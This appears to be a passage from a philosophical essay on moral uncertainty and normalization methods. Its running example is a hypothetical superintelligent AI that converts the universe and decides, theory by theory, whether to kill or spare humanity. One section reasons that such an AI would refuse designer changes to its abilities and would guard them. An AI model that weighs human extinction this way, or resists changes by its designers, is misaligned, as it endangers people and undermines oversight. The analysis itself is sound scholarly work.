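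The view with a ceiling on value but no floor can also favour extinction. Forethought calculates that if a single star's worth of utopia nearly reaches the ceiling, a chance of more than one in 10^22 that the accessible universe becomes a hell would make humanity's survival bad in expectation. The Milky Way has only roughly 5 × 10^11 stars, so the survival of a human preserve there would be bad in expectation if its chance of becoming a hell exceeded about 2 × 10^−12. On a scale that runs down to −10^22, even a 1% chance of that hell would reduce expected value by only 5 × 10^−13 of the range, a hundredth of the loss from sparing the Milky Way on U.

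Theories that cap total good and total bad separately before adding them together pose a greater threat to humanity. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider a view of this kind, on which one star system of utopia gets at least halfway to the cap on good and one star system of misery gets at least halfway to the cap on bad. Even if all the other 10^22 stars were full of good lives, a single star system of misery would remove more than half of the achievable value.

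Suppose such a view counts hedonium as good, and the AI can make hedonium that contains no suffering. Converting everything to hedonium then comes close to the ceiling. If the AI instead leaves humans free to run the Milky Way, and one part in a billion of what they do with it is as bad as their best is good, there will be about 500 star systems' worth of bad. That much bad is close to the floor, so it roughly cancels the good. With the ceiling at 1 and the floor at −1, sparing humanity lowers the universe's value from about 1 to about 0, which is half the range. A 2% credence in this view would outweigh a credence of almost 1% in the satiable version of H.

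The AI could reduce the loss by watching over the preserve and preventing the worst cruelty there. Preventing serious suffering is one of the few aims that nearly all the theories share. Shulman and Bostrom include it in the policy they think different moral outlooks could share, even if humans are somewhat worse off for it. But one part in 500 billion of the Milky Way is a star system's worth of suffering, so the AI would have to keep suffering in the preserve well below that level. The humans there would then have to live under close supervision, which reduces the gain from sparing them on theories that value their freedom as well as their survival.

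## Which options should count, and what happens as an agent gains power

The sparing thresholds so far assume the AI has a fixed set of options. But a superintelligence would probably acquire its options in stages, and it might have to decide what to do about humanity while it still controlled very little. Its decision then depends on whether its scale reflects only the options it has at the time, the options it expects to have later, or even options it will never have.

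### One scale for each decision, or one for all

Narrow normalization sets a new scale for each decision, using only the options available in it. Broad normalization sets a single scale for every decision the agent might face. The terms are Amartya Sen's. The broad form that *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* recommends averages each theory's range or variance over the option sets the agent might face. With D for a set of options and P(D) for the probability of facing it, the scale factor for range normalization is

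R_i = Σ_D P(D) × (highest v_i in D − lowest v_i in D)

One argument for the broad form is that a decision can matter a great deal on one theory and very little on another. Suppose an agent has 60% credence in utilitarianism and 40% in Kantianism, and is equally likely to face each of two decisions. In the first, it can lie or tell the truth, and lying is better by 1 on utilitarianism and worse by 9 on Kantianism. In the second, it can give money to a very effective charity or keep a trivial promise, and giving is better by 9 on utilitarianism and worse by 1 on Kantianism.

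Narrow normalization turns all four gaps into 1, so the agent follows utilitarianism in both cases, by 0.6 to 0.4. Broad range normalization divides each gap by the theory's average range, which is 5 for both theories, so the gaps of 1 become 0.2 and the gaps of 9 become 1.8. The agent now follows the theory with the larger gap in each case, telling the truth by 0.72 to 0.12 and giving the money by 1.08 to 0.08.

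### Why every narrow method gives circular advice

The second argument is a proof that narrow methods can rank options in a circle. It needs three options and three theories.

| Option | R (credence 0.4) | S (credence 0.3) | T (credence 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose the agent has to choose between A and B only. On each theory, one option is better than the other, and any narrow method has to give every theory the same gap between them. We can set the better option at 1 and the worse at 0. B is better on R and T, so it scores 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7, against 0.3 for A. Between B and C, C is better on R and S, and wins by 0.7 to 0.3. Between C and A, A is better on S and T, and wins by 0.6 to 0.4. So the agent should choose B over A, C over B, and A over C.

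The proof works whichever statistic the method equalizes. With two options, every normalization favors the one with more credence behind it. This holds even if the options have unequal weights, because if one has weight m, the standard deviation is the gap multiplied by √(m(1 − m)), and m is the same for every theory.

A broad method avoids the cycle because it uses the same scale for every choice. If the scale comes from all three options, every theory has the same range and the same variance, so the table's numbers need no rescaling. A then scores 0.9, B 1.0 and C 1.1, and these scores also determine every pairwise choice.

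With the same numbers, a narrow agent changes its choice when it loses an option it wasn't going to take. It chooses C when all three options are available but switches to A if B disappears. MacAskill and colleagues give a similar case for the Borda rule, in which a manager is hiring one of three job applicants and his choice between the best two changes when the third withdraws.

Economists usually illustrate the danger of circular rankings with a money pump. An agent that holds A pays a small fee to swap it for B, another to swap B for C, and a third to swap C for A, so it ends up with A again but less money. MacAskill and his co-authors consider such arguments dubious and cite the philosopher Arif Ahmed, who argues that an agent with circular preferences can avoid the trap. Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, replies that a very minimal use of backward induction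 (reasoning from the last choice to the first) is enough to rebut Ahmed's defence.

William MacAskill and Toby Ord helped write both the 2020 article that recommends broad methods and the 2020 book that tentatively recommends narrow ones. The book's main reason is practical. An agent using a broad method needs to know roughly where an option lies among all the options it might ever face, and usually it has no idea. The book also holds that the argument from unequal stakes fails when theories are truly incomparable, since there is then no fact about which theory has more at stake in a decision. In response to the practical worry, the article argues that a broad method can be the correct standard for a choice even if nobody can apply it.

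That reply is reasonable for humans, who can use a rule of thumb and hope it approximates the standard. It is less helpful for an AI, because its builders have to specify a calculation the system can carry out. The objection to narrow methods is also stronger for an AI whose options change quickly, as the example of a growing agent will show.

### Four candidate sets

An agent that wants a broad scale still has to decide how broad to make it. The proposals differ most clearly in how they treat acts that the agent could perform but never would, such as creating a vast number of people to kill them.

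| Options that count | Effect of an act the agent would never perform | What can change the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Those available in the present decision | Counts whenever it is available | Every new decision |
| All policies the agent could follow (Armstrong) | Counts in every decision | Gaining or losing an ability, or finding out about one |
| All conceivable options (described by Sepielli) | Counts even if the agent is unable to perform it | Nothing |
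| Options weighted by a fundamental prior (Cotton-Barratt and colleagues) | Counts in proportion to the prior probability of having the option | Nothing |

None of the four excludes the act just because the agent is unwilling to perform it. Weighting options by the probability that the agent will choose them would give such an act little weight, but an agent's choices depend on its scale, so it couldn't know the weights until it had already used them. And an agent certain of its plan would give one option all the weight, which would make every theory's variance zero.

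Counting all conceivable options causes trouble for theories that have no best or worst option. It also causes trouble for the many moral views on which an option's choice-worthiness depends on what else the agent could have done. Carrying one child out of a fire may be heroic if only one is within reach, but shameful if the rescuer could just as easily have carried two. On such views, "save one child" has no single value to include in a list of all conceivable options.

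A fundamental prior gives improbable options less weight, but they can still have a large influence. Suppose an agent's ordinary decisions have a range of 10 on U, and it has a prior probability of one in 10^15 of facing a decision with a range of 10^20. That decision adds 100,000 to the average range, so an ordinary difference of 10 shrinks to about 0.0001 after normalization.

Averaging variances makes the effect stronger, because variance squares the stakes before they are weighted by probability. If the improbable decision has two equally weighted options, U's standard deviation is about 1.6 × 10^12, and normalization shrinks the ordinary difference to about 6 × 10^−12. Within a single set of options, variance normalization shrinks the ordinary differences of a theory with rare extremes less than range normalization does. The reverse holds when the extremes are rare because the decisions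 themselves are improbable.

### Why the weights should not follow the evidence

If the scale depends on the agent's current credences, each discovery changes it, and the agent can foresee that it will regret its own choices. This is a reason to use probabilities that ignore everything the agent has learned, though doing so may seem odd.

Suppose an agent has 0.8 credence in U and 0.2 in H, and uses broad range normalization with its current probabilities. It gives 90% probability to ordinary decisions, which have a range of 10 on both theories, and 10% to a great decision, which has a range of 1,000 on U and 10 on H. The average range is therefore 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 109 on U, and 10 on H. The agent must now sign one of two irrevocable contracts, *a*, which is better by 10 on U, or *b*, which is better by 10 on H. After normalizing and weighting by credence, the advantage of *a* is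 0.8 × 10/109 ≈ 0.07 and the advantage of *b* is 0.2 × 10/10 = 0.2, so the agent signs *b*.

Next week the agent will learn whether the great decision is coming. There is a 90% chance that it is not, in which case U's range falls to 10 and *a* would have won by 0.8 to 0.2. So the agent signs *b* while expecting to wish it had signed *a*, although the news is not evidence about the contracts or about which theory is true. It would even give something up to sign before the news arrives, since by its present scale the news could only lead it to choose wrongly.

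Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors concede that people have different priors, so the right scale already varies from person to person, and one might ask why it shouldn't also vary from day to day. They answer that this would lead to conflicts like the one over the contracts. With a fundamental prior, the scale is the same before and after the news.

They leave open where the prior comes from. A subjective Bayesian holds that evidence should change beliefs in a fixed way but allows any consistent starting point, so the prior is a brute fact about the agent's psychology. An objective Bayesian holds that there are correct starting probabilities, or at least limits on them. On the subjective view, the weight an AI gives each moral theory would depend partly on accidents of how its developers built it.

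Gustafsson finds it implausible that what a conscientious agent should do now depends on its priors in the past. He also cites Marcus Pivato's review of *Moral Uncertainty*, in which Pivato objects that the book never justifies its measure over options. A defender can reply that an agent still uses its fundamental prior whenever it interprets new evidence. That answers the objection about the past, but Pivato's objection remains, because using a prior to interpret evidence is no reason to also use it to set the exchange rate between moral theories.

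### From one planet to 20 billion galaxies

Suppose an AI controls only one planet, and humans would need half of it. Sparing them lowers U by half of its range, but raises a satiable H that depends only on their survival by its whole range. The sparing threshold is then 0.5 / (0.5 + 1), or one third, and it falls as the AI gains resources.

| Resources the AI controls | Cost of sparing, as a share of U's range | Sparing threshold | Choice at 0.2 credence in H |
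|---|---|---|---|
| One planet | 1/2 | 1/3 | Kill |
| Three planets, with humans on half of one | 1/6 | 1/7 | Spare |
| 20 billion galaxies, with the Milky Way left to humans | 5 × 10^−11 | 5 × 10^−11 | Spare |

An AI with 0.2 credence in H that normalizes narrowly would therefore kill humanity at the first stage, by 0.8 to 0.6, although it would have spared humanity at the later stages. Its decision would change once it controlled a little more than two planets' worth of resources, but by then everyone would already be dead.

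Foreseeing its own expansion may not keep the AI from making this mistake, because the range of its present options can stay narrow even when it knows exactly what will happen. Suppose it will expand across the universe whatever it does about humanity, and that the expansion is worth E on U. Its present options are worth E + 1 if it takes the whole planet, E + 0.5 if it takes half, and E if it takes none. The range is still 1, because the expansion adds the same amount to each option. The AI sees that its later self will weigh things differently and kills the humans anyway, since neither U nor H assigns any value to agreeing with one's later self.

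Normalizing over whole policies removes the conflict. One policy is never to expand, and it scores E lower on U than otherwise similar policies that include expansion. The range of U is therefore about E, the half-planet is a negligible part of it, and the AI spares the humans from the start. This can hold even if expansion is very unlikely. If the AI assigns a probability of one in 10^21 to getting the chance to take all 10^22 accessible star systems, and counts one planet's worth of value for each star, expansion adds 10 to the range of U. The loss from sparing humans falls to 0.5 / 11, or about 0.045 of the range, and a credence of 0.2 in H is more than enough for the AI to spare them.

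If the AI doesn't foresee expansion at all, every policy it considers is confined to the planet, and the threshold stays at one third. Fixing the scale at that stage and never revising it would be worse still in one respect. An AI with 0.4 credence in H would spare humans on their half of the planet, but after expanding, it would still measure U in units of one planet. Leaving the rest of the Milky Way alone would then mean giving up hundreds of billions of units of U for a gain on H that could never exceed 1, so the AI would convert the galaxy up to the edge of the preserve.

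Foresight makes the AI consistent, but it does not always favour humans. Suppose that on H the badness of killings adds up. An AI confined to one planet has no resources to spare for creating victims, so the worst it can do is kill the people who are there. The threshold is again one third, so at 0.4 credence in H it spares them. Later it can create and kill 10^40 people. If each star again counts for one planet's worth of value, leaving humans their half-planet now gives up only 5 × 10^−23 of U's range, but it gains only 8 × 10^−31 of H's, so the threshold rises to almost 1. A narrow AI would protect humanity while it was weak and destroy it once it was strong. A broad AI that foresaw this would use the later scale from the start and kill humanity at the first opportunity. With only 10^30 possible victims, the threshold for leaving humans the half-planet would be about 0.6%, and both AIs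 would spare them.

### Gaining and giving up abilities

When the scale depends on what the agent can do, anything that changes its abilities also changes how much each theory counts. This holds for narrow normalization and for Armstrong's policies if the agent recalculates over time.

Removing an ability that an AI would never use can stop it from killing everyone. The AI that can create and kill 10^40 people, with even credence in U and the additive version of H, has no wish to create victims, but it would kill everyone now alive because it has that ability. If its designers permanently remove the ability, the worst it can do on H is kill the eight billion people alive today. Sparing them then gains the whole of H's range, so the AI spares them. Even the threshold for leaving them the whole Milky Way falls from almost 1 to 5 × 10^−11.

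However, the AI would not make this change itself, because it would judge the change by its current scale, on which a future where it spares humanity is slightly worse than one where it doesn't. Likewise, an AI whose current scale favours H would refuse a new power to create victims, even if it were free, because it would foresee what it would do afterwards. Such an agent therefore has a reason, apart from their usefulness, to guard its abilities, and an outsider who wants to influence it has a reason to add to them or remove some.

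A related method, discussed online, would combine a person's conflicting values into goals for an AI by rescaling each value so that the gap between the best and worst the person could do is the same for all of them. A critic asked how capable the person is supposed to be. If the value is pleasure and the person could do anything, the best policy is to take over the universe and fill it with hedonium, matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. A realistic human might end up with a one in eight billion share of the universe, which would make the gap eight billion times smaller. For a value with strongly diminishing returns, the gap might shrink by a factor of only 2, or 100. Whether the method assumes a realistic or an unlimited person could therefore determine which value prevails.

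The method's defender chose to count what the person could realistically do. The critic objected that two people with identical values would then pass on different values to an AI just because one was more capable. The defender answered that the gap is supposed to measure how much is at stake in the person's choice, so someone who is about to program a powerful AI should count that effect in full. This partly answers the objection, since both people would be about to do the same thing, but it brings back the enormous gaps that a realistic standard was supposed to exclude.

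They also disagreed about when to set the scale. The defender accepted that it would shift over time and proposed calculating it once and never again. The critic thought the near certainty of regretting this showed a flaw in the idea. The defender replied that every method that depends on future stakes must have this feature. In the defender's example, a value can be worth 0 or 1 depending on what happens in the next day, and can change by at most 10^−10 after that. Setting the scale two days late stretches the remaining gap of 10^−10 to full size, which gives it ten billion times as much weight as before. The defender added that using some ideal moment in the past would still require choosing that moment. The critic preferred to keep options open and to treat normalization as a second-best option for when time runs out.

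### Gustafsson's sequential argument

The agent with the contracts regrets a choice when it gets news about its future options. Gustafsson constructs a case in which the news is about morality, and the agent acts in a way that is worse, on every theory it takes seriously, than something else it could have done.

An agent has 50% credence in each of two theories, T1 and T2. A new paper contains a compelling argument for one of them, and the agent will soon learn which. Its credence in that theory will rise to 60%. It will then face one choice, determined by which theory the paper supports.

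| News | Option | Value on T1 | Value on T2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favours T1 | Up | 5 | 1 |
| Favours T1 | Down | 4 | 4 |
| Favours T2 | Up | 1 | 5 |
| Favours T2 | Down | 4 | 4 |

Whichever news arrives, the agent has only two options, so every narrow method follows the credences and the agent goes up. If T1 is true, there is a 60% chance that the news favours T1, so the expected value of this plan on T1 is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4. By symmetry, it is also 3.4 on T2. Going down whatever the news is worth 4 on both. The agent therefore knows before the news arrives, without comparing the theories, that its plan is worse on both than always going down. In general, if the news shifts the agent's credence by ε, always going up is worth 3 + 4ε, which is less than 4 whenever ε is below one quarter.

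This case is harder to dismiss than the earlier one with two trades, because the agent makes only a single choice. In the earlier case, the agent lost on both theories only if the values of Monday's and Tuesday's choices added up. One might still think it contrived that the stakes depend on which theory the paper supports, so Gustafsson gives another version in which a random event, independent of the paper, determines which of two choices the agent faces. In one choice, going up is worth 7 on T1 and 1 on T2, and in the other it is the reverse. Going down is always worth 6. The agent goes up only when that is better on the theory it has come to favour. With a shift in credence of 0.1, this policy is worth 5.3 on each theory, while always going down is worth 6.

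Gustafsson argues that the problem affects every method that avoids comparing theories, including following one's favourite theory, the Borda rule, and range and variance normalization over the available options. In each choice, these methods can use only the information that two theories disagree and that one has slightly more credence.

The defender could respond that the agent should choose a plan at the start and stick to it, which philosophers call resolute choice. With a shift of 0.1, the four possible plans have the following values.

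| Plan | Expected value on T1 | Expected value on T2 |
|---|---|---|
| Up whatever the news | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Down whatever the news | 4 | 4 |
| Up only if the news favours T1 | 4.6 | 2.8 |
| Up only if the news favours T2 | 2.8 | 4.6 |

Both theories have the same range over these plans, so the agent can average the two columns, and it chooses to go down regardless of what it learns. Gustafsson objects that a conscientious agent should not ignore new moral evidence, and that nothing makes the starting point special. Resolute choice also lets options that are no longer reachable affect what the agent does now.

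His objection about evidence doesn't apply to an agent that keeps its original scale but lets its credences change. T1's range is 1 in the choice that follows news favouring T1 and 3 in the other, while T2's ranges are 3 and 1. Both average 2, so a broad scale leaves the numbers unchanged. When the news favours T1, the agent values going up at 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4 and going down at 4, so it goes down. The agent would have gone up if the paper had raised its credence in T1 above 75%. It does respond to evidence, but the evidence here is too weak to justify the risk.

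Gustafsson recognizes that a constant exchange rate has this effect. He shows that MEC satisfies both of his requirements if the agent keeps the same exchange rates throughout, even arbitrary ones, and he concludes that it may still be our best approach. His argument is therefore much stronger against narrow normalization than against a scale that never changes, where it is weak. He and Cotton-Barratt's group still disagree about whether a fundamental prior makes the exchange rate any less arbitrary.

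A growing AI would face both kinds of change, because it would keep discovering new options and moral arguments. If it also recalculates its scale for each decision, some of its mistakes could be irreversible.

### What happened when researchers built such agents

In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, first released in 2020, Adrien Ecoffet and Joel Lehman trained small neural networks to act on variance normalization. Their agents moved around a grid in versions of the trolley problem, where a runaway trolley is heading for up to ten people and the agent can reach a switch that diverts it towards one person. In their version of utilitarianism, the value of an outcome is minus the number of people harmed, while their version of deontology counts only harm that the agent causes.

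Philosophers usually discuss options as if the agent could pick a possible world, but an agent in a grid picks one small move at a time, so Ecoffet and Lehman had to decide which variance to equalize. For each theory, they trained a network to predict how much choice-worthiness would follow from each move if the agent then continued with its current behaviour. They took the variance of these predictions across the possible moves in each state, weighting all moves equally, and averaged it over the states the agent encountered under its own policy. Another network learned to estimate this average for any credences, so they could change the credences without retraining the agent.

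This is a broad method in which the agent's own behaviour determines the probability of facing each decision. The agents responded sensibly to the stakes, needing less credence in utilitarianism to use the switch when more people were in danger.

Ecoffet and Lehman then gave the agent the option of triggering a "doomsday" event, worth −300 on utilitarianism and −10 on deontology. No agent ever preferred this option, but its availability made them leave the switch alone in many cases where they had previously used it. A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose five people are in danger, and the agent treats the case as a single decision with equally weighted options. Without doomsday, it uses the switch if its credence in utilitarianism is above 50%. Adding doomsday raises utilitarianism's standard deviation from 2 to 140 and deontology's from 0.5 to 4.5, so the agent needs a credence of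 89%.

Removing the doomsday option because both theories reject it would work here, but Ecoffet and Lehman point out that a third theory favouring doomsday would bring the option back, however little credence it had. They suggest counting only the moves the agent's policy actually makes, but leave the idea for later work.

They also constructed a case in which their algorithm can never settle on a first move. The agent has equal credence in two theories that favour different first moves, and its move determines which state it reaches next. If it goes one way, the states it visits give the first theory a variance of 1,252 and the second 1,300, so the first theory gets slightly more weight. That theory favours going the other way. Once the agent does so, the two variances are reversed, and it switches back. Ecoffet and Lehman expect that an algorithm able to choose at random would settle on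 going each way half the time.

The difficulty would probably grow with the agent's power, since a more powerful agent has more influence over the decisions it will face. Also, whatever the algorithm, an agent that learns its variances in training learns them from the options it has then. If it trains in a small world and then acts in a large one, its scale will be out of date, like that of the AI that measured the universe in planets.

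In *Accounting for Context*, Szabo and Modgil (2025) propose changing the weight of a theory with the agent's circumstances instead of keeping credences fixed. Their example is a firefighting robot that can either save one patient or rescue a supply of insulin that might save many people if a blockade continues. The robot has little time or computing power, so its prediction about the blockade is unreliable. They would therefore multiply its credence in utilitarianism by a small factor, such as 0.1, when it evaluates saving the insulin.

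A rule like this would affect a growing AI at the most dangerous stage. Suppose the AI on one planet has 0.8 credence in U and 0.2 in H, and predicts so poorly that it applies the factor of 0.1 to U throughout. The weights become 0.08 and 0.2, so H gets 71% of the total, well above the threshold of one third, and humans survive. As the AI improves, the factor rises towards 1 and H's share falls back to 20%. If H is satiable, the AI will by then have more than enough resources to spare humans at that credence. If killings add up on H, the rule may only delay the outcome, because the AI gives H less weight just as it gains the ability to create victims.

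Even in small cases, the rule can lead MEC to recommend an action that is worse than an alternative on every theory. This can happen when the factor varies from one action to another, as it does for the robot. Such an action is worse whichever theory is true, and the agent's difficulty in predicting consequences gives it no reason to choose it. Szabo and Modgil instead blame methods that ignore context, and compare the result to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses when one combines the groups. A factor that is the same for every action, like the one in the planet example, avoids the problem.

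## Methods that depend less on the options available

Range and variance normalization set the exchange rate between theories using the agent's options, so the rate changes when the options change. An agent could instead fix the rate using something the theories have in common, or treat the theories as parties to a bargain, which needs no exchange rate.

The same test case is used for every method. An AI has 1% credence in H and 99% in U. It can convert all 20 billion galaxies, or all except the Milky Way. Sparing the Milky Way loses 5 × 10^−11 of the total value on U. In most of what follows, H assigns 1 to the survival of existing humans and 0 to their extinction.

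### Making theories agree on one difference

An agent can use the difference in value between two outcomes as an anchor, assuming that it is equally large on every theory. Saving a life is a natural choice. Suppose the AI assumes that saving one existing person is worth the same on U and H, and that on U it is worth as much as creating one happy being. New options can't change this rate. But the AI then compares the Milky Way's 10^45 happy beings with eight billion lives, as it did when it took both theories at face value, and it spares humanity only if its credence in U is below about 8 × 10^−36. Even a preserve of one star system would mean creating 2 × 10^33 fewer happy beings.

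With this anchor, U's stakes grow with the AI's reach, so fanaticism returns. A credence in U of one in 10^30 would be enough for conversion.

The reader of Armstrong's *Intertheoretic utility comparison* who complained about extreme counterfactuals suggested instead making one dollar worth the same on every theory. Money doesn't matter on some theories, so the reader proposed using a small fraction of everything the agent owns. Armstrong objected that the value of one more dollar reflects only a theory's local properties, and that two very similar theories could get very different weights. The reader answered that most decisions concern small changes anyway.

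For a superintelligence, a "dollar" might be a star system. On U every star system is worth the same, but on H the one where humans live may be worth far more than any other. If the AI anchors on that system, human survival counts for as much as one star system does on U. The AI then spares the solar system only if its credence in H is above one half, and spares the whole Milky Way only if its credence is almost 1. If it anchors on a second star system, which might be worth only a millionth as much on H, survival counts for a million star systems, and the AI spares the solar system if its credence in H is above one in a million. At 1% credence in H, the AI kills everyone under the first anchor and leaves them the solar system under the second.

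Recalculating the anchor makes things worse. Suppose that under H, value grows with the logarithm of the resources humans have. Halving their share then doubles the value under H of giving them one more galaxy, so the AI halves H's weight to keep the galaxy's value equal on both theories. The less humans have, the less H counts, and humans end up with nothing. The reader noticed this flaw and withdrew the proposal for moral uncertainty, but still thought it sensible for learning one person's values.

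A third anchor, the gap between extinction and the best feasible future, again leads the AI to spare the Milky Way. The next table compares it with other anchors, using the three utilitarian views from Moorhouse and MacAskill. The last column shows whether their cautious or ambitious option wins, taking dystopia as the worst feasible future.

| Difference on which the views agree | Value of the utopia, as a share of the best future | Better option |
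|---|---|---|
| Extinction to best | 0.533 | Cautious |
| Worst to best | 0.40 | Ambitious |
| Worst to extinction | 0.40 | Ambitious |
| A different difference for each pair of views | 0.00026 | Ambitious, by ten to one |

The last row follows a 2025 proposal by Moorhouse and MacAskill to compare the views two at a time. The view without limits and the view that limits value only from above agree about every choice between bad futures, so it is natural to treat their worst futures as equally bad. The two views with an upper limit agree about every choice between good futures, so their best futures can count as equally good. Linking these comparisons multiplies the unlimited view's values by 10,000, and that view then dominates. I find the reasons for each link more convincing than any single anchor, but the result is fanatical in the same way as the result for a life saved.

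The first three rows use the best or worst feasible future, so they are open to the cosmology objection. An anchor can also fail for a particular theory. On strict negative utilitarianism, which counts only suffering, extinction is as good as the best future, so the gap between them is zero. If a similar view gave happiness a trillionth of the weight of suffering, scaling its small gap up to 1 would put a universe of suffering at about −10^12. A one-in-a-billion credence in that view would then outweigh everything at stake between extinction and the best future on all the other theories.

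### Comparing only theories that share principles

Tarsney's more modest proposal is to look for comparability classes, which are groups of theories with enough shared content to settle the exchange rate between them. His example is Clara, who is certain that morality consists in producing the best consequences. She has credence p in hedonism, on which only pleasure has value, and 1 − p in a theory on which beauty also has value. Both theories value pleasure equally, so she can score an option by its pleasure plus (1 − p) times its beauty, measuring beauty by the amount of pleasure the second theory counts as equally valuable. At even credence, 10 units of pleasure beat 7 of pleasure and 5 of beauty, which score 9.5.

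If H and U belong to the same class, this method is bad for humans. Suppose H assigns pleasure the same value as U does, but also assigns a special value to the survival of existing people. The AI counts the lost pleasure in full, since each theory includes it, but counts survival at only 1%. If a galaxy could hold 10^45 happy beings, survival would have to be worth more than 10^47 happy lives on H to outweigh the loss of one galaxy.

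Theories that impose absolute duties can form a class too. Tarsney imagines David, who is sure that a prohibition applies whenever he is more than 50% confident that an act would violate it, but unsure whether it is wrong to kill an innocent person who threatens others. He can treat this moral doubt like a doubt about the facts and refrain only if he thinks the act is more likely than not to be forbidden. An AI that reasoned this way, and had 60% credence that killing people to make room for happier beings is forbidden, would not do so however many galaxies it could reach, but at 40% it would not have that reason to refrain.

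Tarsney's method doesn't require an exact rate. Simone is unsure whether the interests of badly off people count twice as much as everyone else's and, if they do, whether that is because theirs count for more or because everyone else's count for less. She can still act whenever every rate in the permitted range favours the same option.

Tarsney admits that comparability classes "may turn out to be few, small, and far between". Even theories that agree about pleasure may not be comparable if Clara's credence in them depends on different views about what value is. When classes conflict, he suggests that an agent may have to follow its best guess about which class is right. An AI that put U and H in different classes and had 99% credence in U would then follow U and ignore H. Its decision would not depend on the option set, but it would also lose the moral hedging that gave humans a chance.

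### Random policies and random dictators

Max-mean normalization, the rule Armstrong prefers, scales each utility function so that the gap between a random policy and the best one is the same for all of them. It works well in the test case. A random arrangement of the universe is worth almost nothing on U and usually kills everyone, so the gap is close to 1 for both functions and the AI spares the Milky Way.

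Max-mean can also protect humans when the badness of killings adds up on H. Suppose the AI could create and kill 10^30 people. Under range normalization, that possibility makes eight billion deaths negligible. Under max-mean, it matters only in proportion to how likely a random policy is to carry it out. At 1% credence in H, the AI still spares humanity if such options have less than about 1.6 × 10^−12 of the total weight.

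Armstrong came to doubt that "acting at random" has a definite meaning. In *Best utility normalisation method to date?* (2019), he points out that an agent producing random output would choose an option with a short command more often than one with a long command. If one option leads to twenty further choices and another leads to none, the agent could count twenty-one equal options or give each of the original two half the weight. A random policy also includes acts that no theory under consideration would recommend.

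He proposed replacing it with the random dictator policy, in which the agent picks a theory at random, with probability equal to its credence, and does whatever is best on that theory. Each theory's scale factor is then the difference in value, on that theory, between its best policy and this lottery. Adding a duplicate option, or an act that isn't best on any theory, doesn't change the scale factors.

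When the method is applied to the AI, the result depends on which of H's best policies the lottery uses. H has more than one because it ranks converting the other galaxies and leaving them alone equally. If the lottery uses the policy that converts everything outside the Milky Way, U's value in the lottery is close to its maximum. The gap for U is then only the value of a single galaxy multiplied by the credence in H, and the sparing threshold is one half. If the lottery uses the policy that leaves the whole universe alone, the gap for U is far larger and the threshold is about 7 × 10^−6. An AI with 1% credence in H therefore converts the Milky Way in the first case and spares it in the second.

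A third theory could determine what the AI does. Suppose the AI has one in a million credence in a theory on which the best policy is to leave the universe untouched, and that H's best policy converts the other galaxies. The third theory adds a millionth of U's total value to the gap for U, which is two million times what H adds. Sparing the Milky Way now loses only 5 × 10^−5 on U after normalization, so the AI spares it. The method ignores options that no theory favours, but an option favoured by an extremely improbable theory can still determine the scale.

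Armstrong also noticed that the method gives extra weight to theories that already have more credence. As an agent's credence in a theory rises, the lottery gets closer to that theory's best policy, so the method divides the theory's values by a smaller number. If two theories with credences of 0.6 and 0.4 favour opposite options, the odds between them are 1.5 to 1 before normalization and 2.25 to 1 after it. Armstrong was unsure how much this problem matters, and the obvious repairs make the scale jump at very low credences.

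A commenter asked what happens when the agent learns the size of the universe. Suppose it gives a 1% chance to a universe of a billion galaxies, otherwise expects one galaxy, and sets the scale from the average. The stakes on total utilitarianism are then about 100 times the average if the universe turns out to be large, and about a ten-millionth of the average if it turns out to be small. The agent puts nearly all its effort into that theory in the first case and nearly none in the second. Armstrong tentatively suggested setting a separate scale for each possible size, but this gives total utilitarianism less weight in larger universes, which is the cosmology objection again. He saw no obvious improvement.

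In *Normalising utility as willingness to pay*, Armstrong interprets several of these methods as measuring how much value someone who accepts only one theory would give up to take control of a decision. In range normalization, they take control from an enemy who would choose the worst option, and in max-mean, from someone choosing at random. Both amounts rise as control brings better options, so a superintelligence's abilities affect the scale in both cases. This interpretation does not cover variance normalization or Nash's bargaining solution.

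### Bargaining from a fallback point

The mathematician John Nash proposed his solution in 1950 for people who can all gain from an agreement but disagree about which one. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, apply it to moral theories. They begin with a fallback point, which for people is what happens if they fail to agree. With d_i for the value of the fallback on theory i, the agent chooses the option with the highest

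product(a) = Π_i (v_i(a) − d_i)^(p_i)

among options that are at least as good as the fallback on every theory. Multiplying one theory's values by 1,000, including its fallback, multiplies every option's product by the same number, so the ranking doesn't change. Nor does it matter if an option that the agent would not have chosen disappears, provided the fallback stays where it is. Splitting a theory into two identical copies has no effect either, because their exponents add up to the original credence.

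When both theories are linear, the result is very different from that of a normalized sum. Suppose humans receive a share x of the universe and U receives the rest, and the fallback is worth 0 on both theories. The product is x^p × (1 − x)^(1 − p). Taking logarithms and setting the slope to zero gives p / x = (1 − p) / (1 − x), so x = p, and humans receive a share of the universe equal to the credence in H. That is 200 million galaxies at a credence of 1%, and almost half of all galaxies at 49%. A normalized sum gives humans nothing in either case.

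The Nash solution also limits fanaticism. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe Heiyau, who is almost sure that insects are not sentient but devotes almost all her time and money to them because about 10^19 are alive at any time. If each use of her resources had linear value and the fallback were 0, the Nash solution would give insects only a share equal to her credence that they are sentient.

With the satiable H, humanity does better still. Conversion has a value of 0 on H, so its product is 0 and sparing the Milky Way beats it. A lottery between the two beats both only when the credence in H is below 5 × 10^−11. At a credence of 5 × 10^−12, the AI would spare humanity with a probability of 10%.

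All of this assumes a fallback of 0, but the choice of fallback can make the method depend on the options again. Unlike with people, there is no fact about what would happen if moral theories failed to agree. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt list several candidates for the fallback. One is each theory's worst value among the available options. Another is each theory's worst value on the Pareto frontier, the set of options for which no alternative is better on one theory without being worse on another. The fallback could also be the random dictator lottery, or something independent of the options, such as doing nothing.

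| Fallback point | What the AI does at 1% credence in H |
|---|---|
| 0 on both theories | Spares the Milky Way |
| Worst available value on each theory, if killings add up on H and the AI could create and kill 10^30 people | Converts everything |
| Worst value on each theory along the Pareto frontier | Spares the Milky Way with a probability of 1% |
| Random dictator, if H's best policy converts the other galaxies | Spares the Milky Way with a probability of 1% |
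| Leaving the universe as it is | Never converts the Milky Way |

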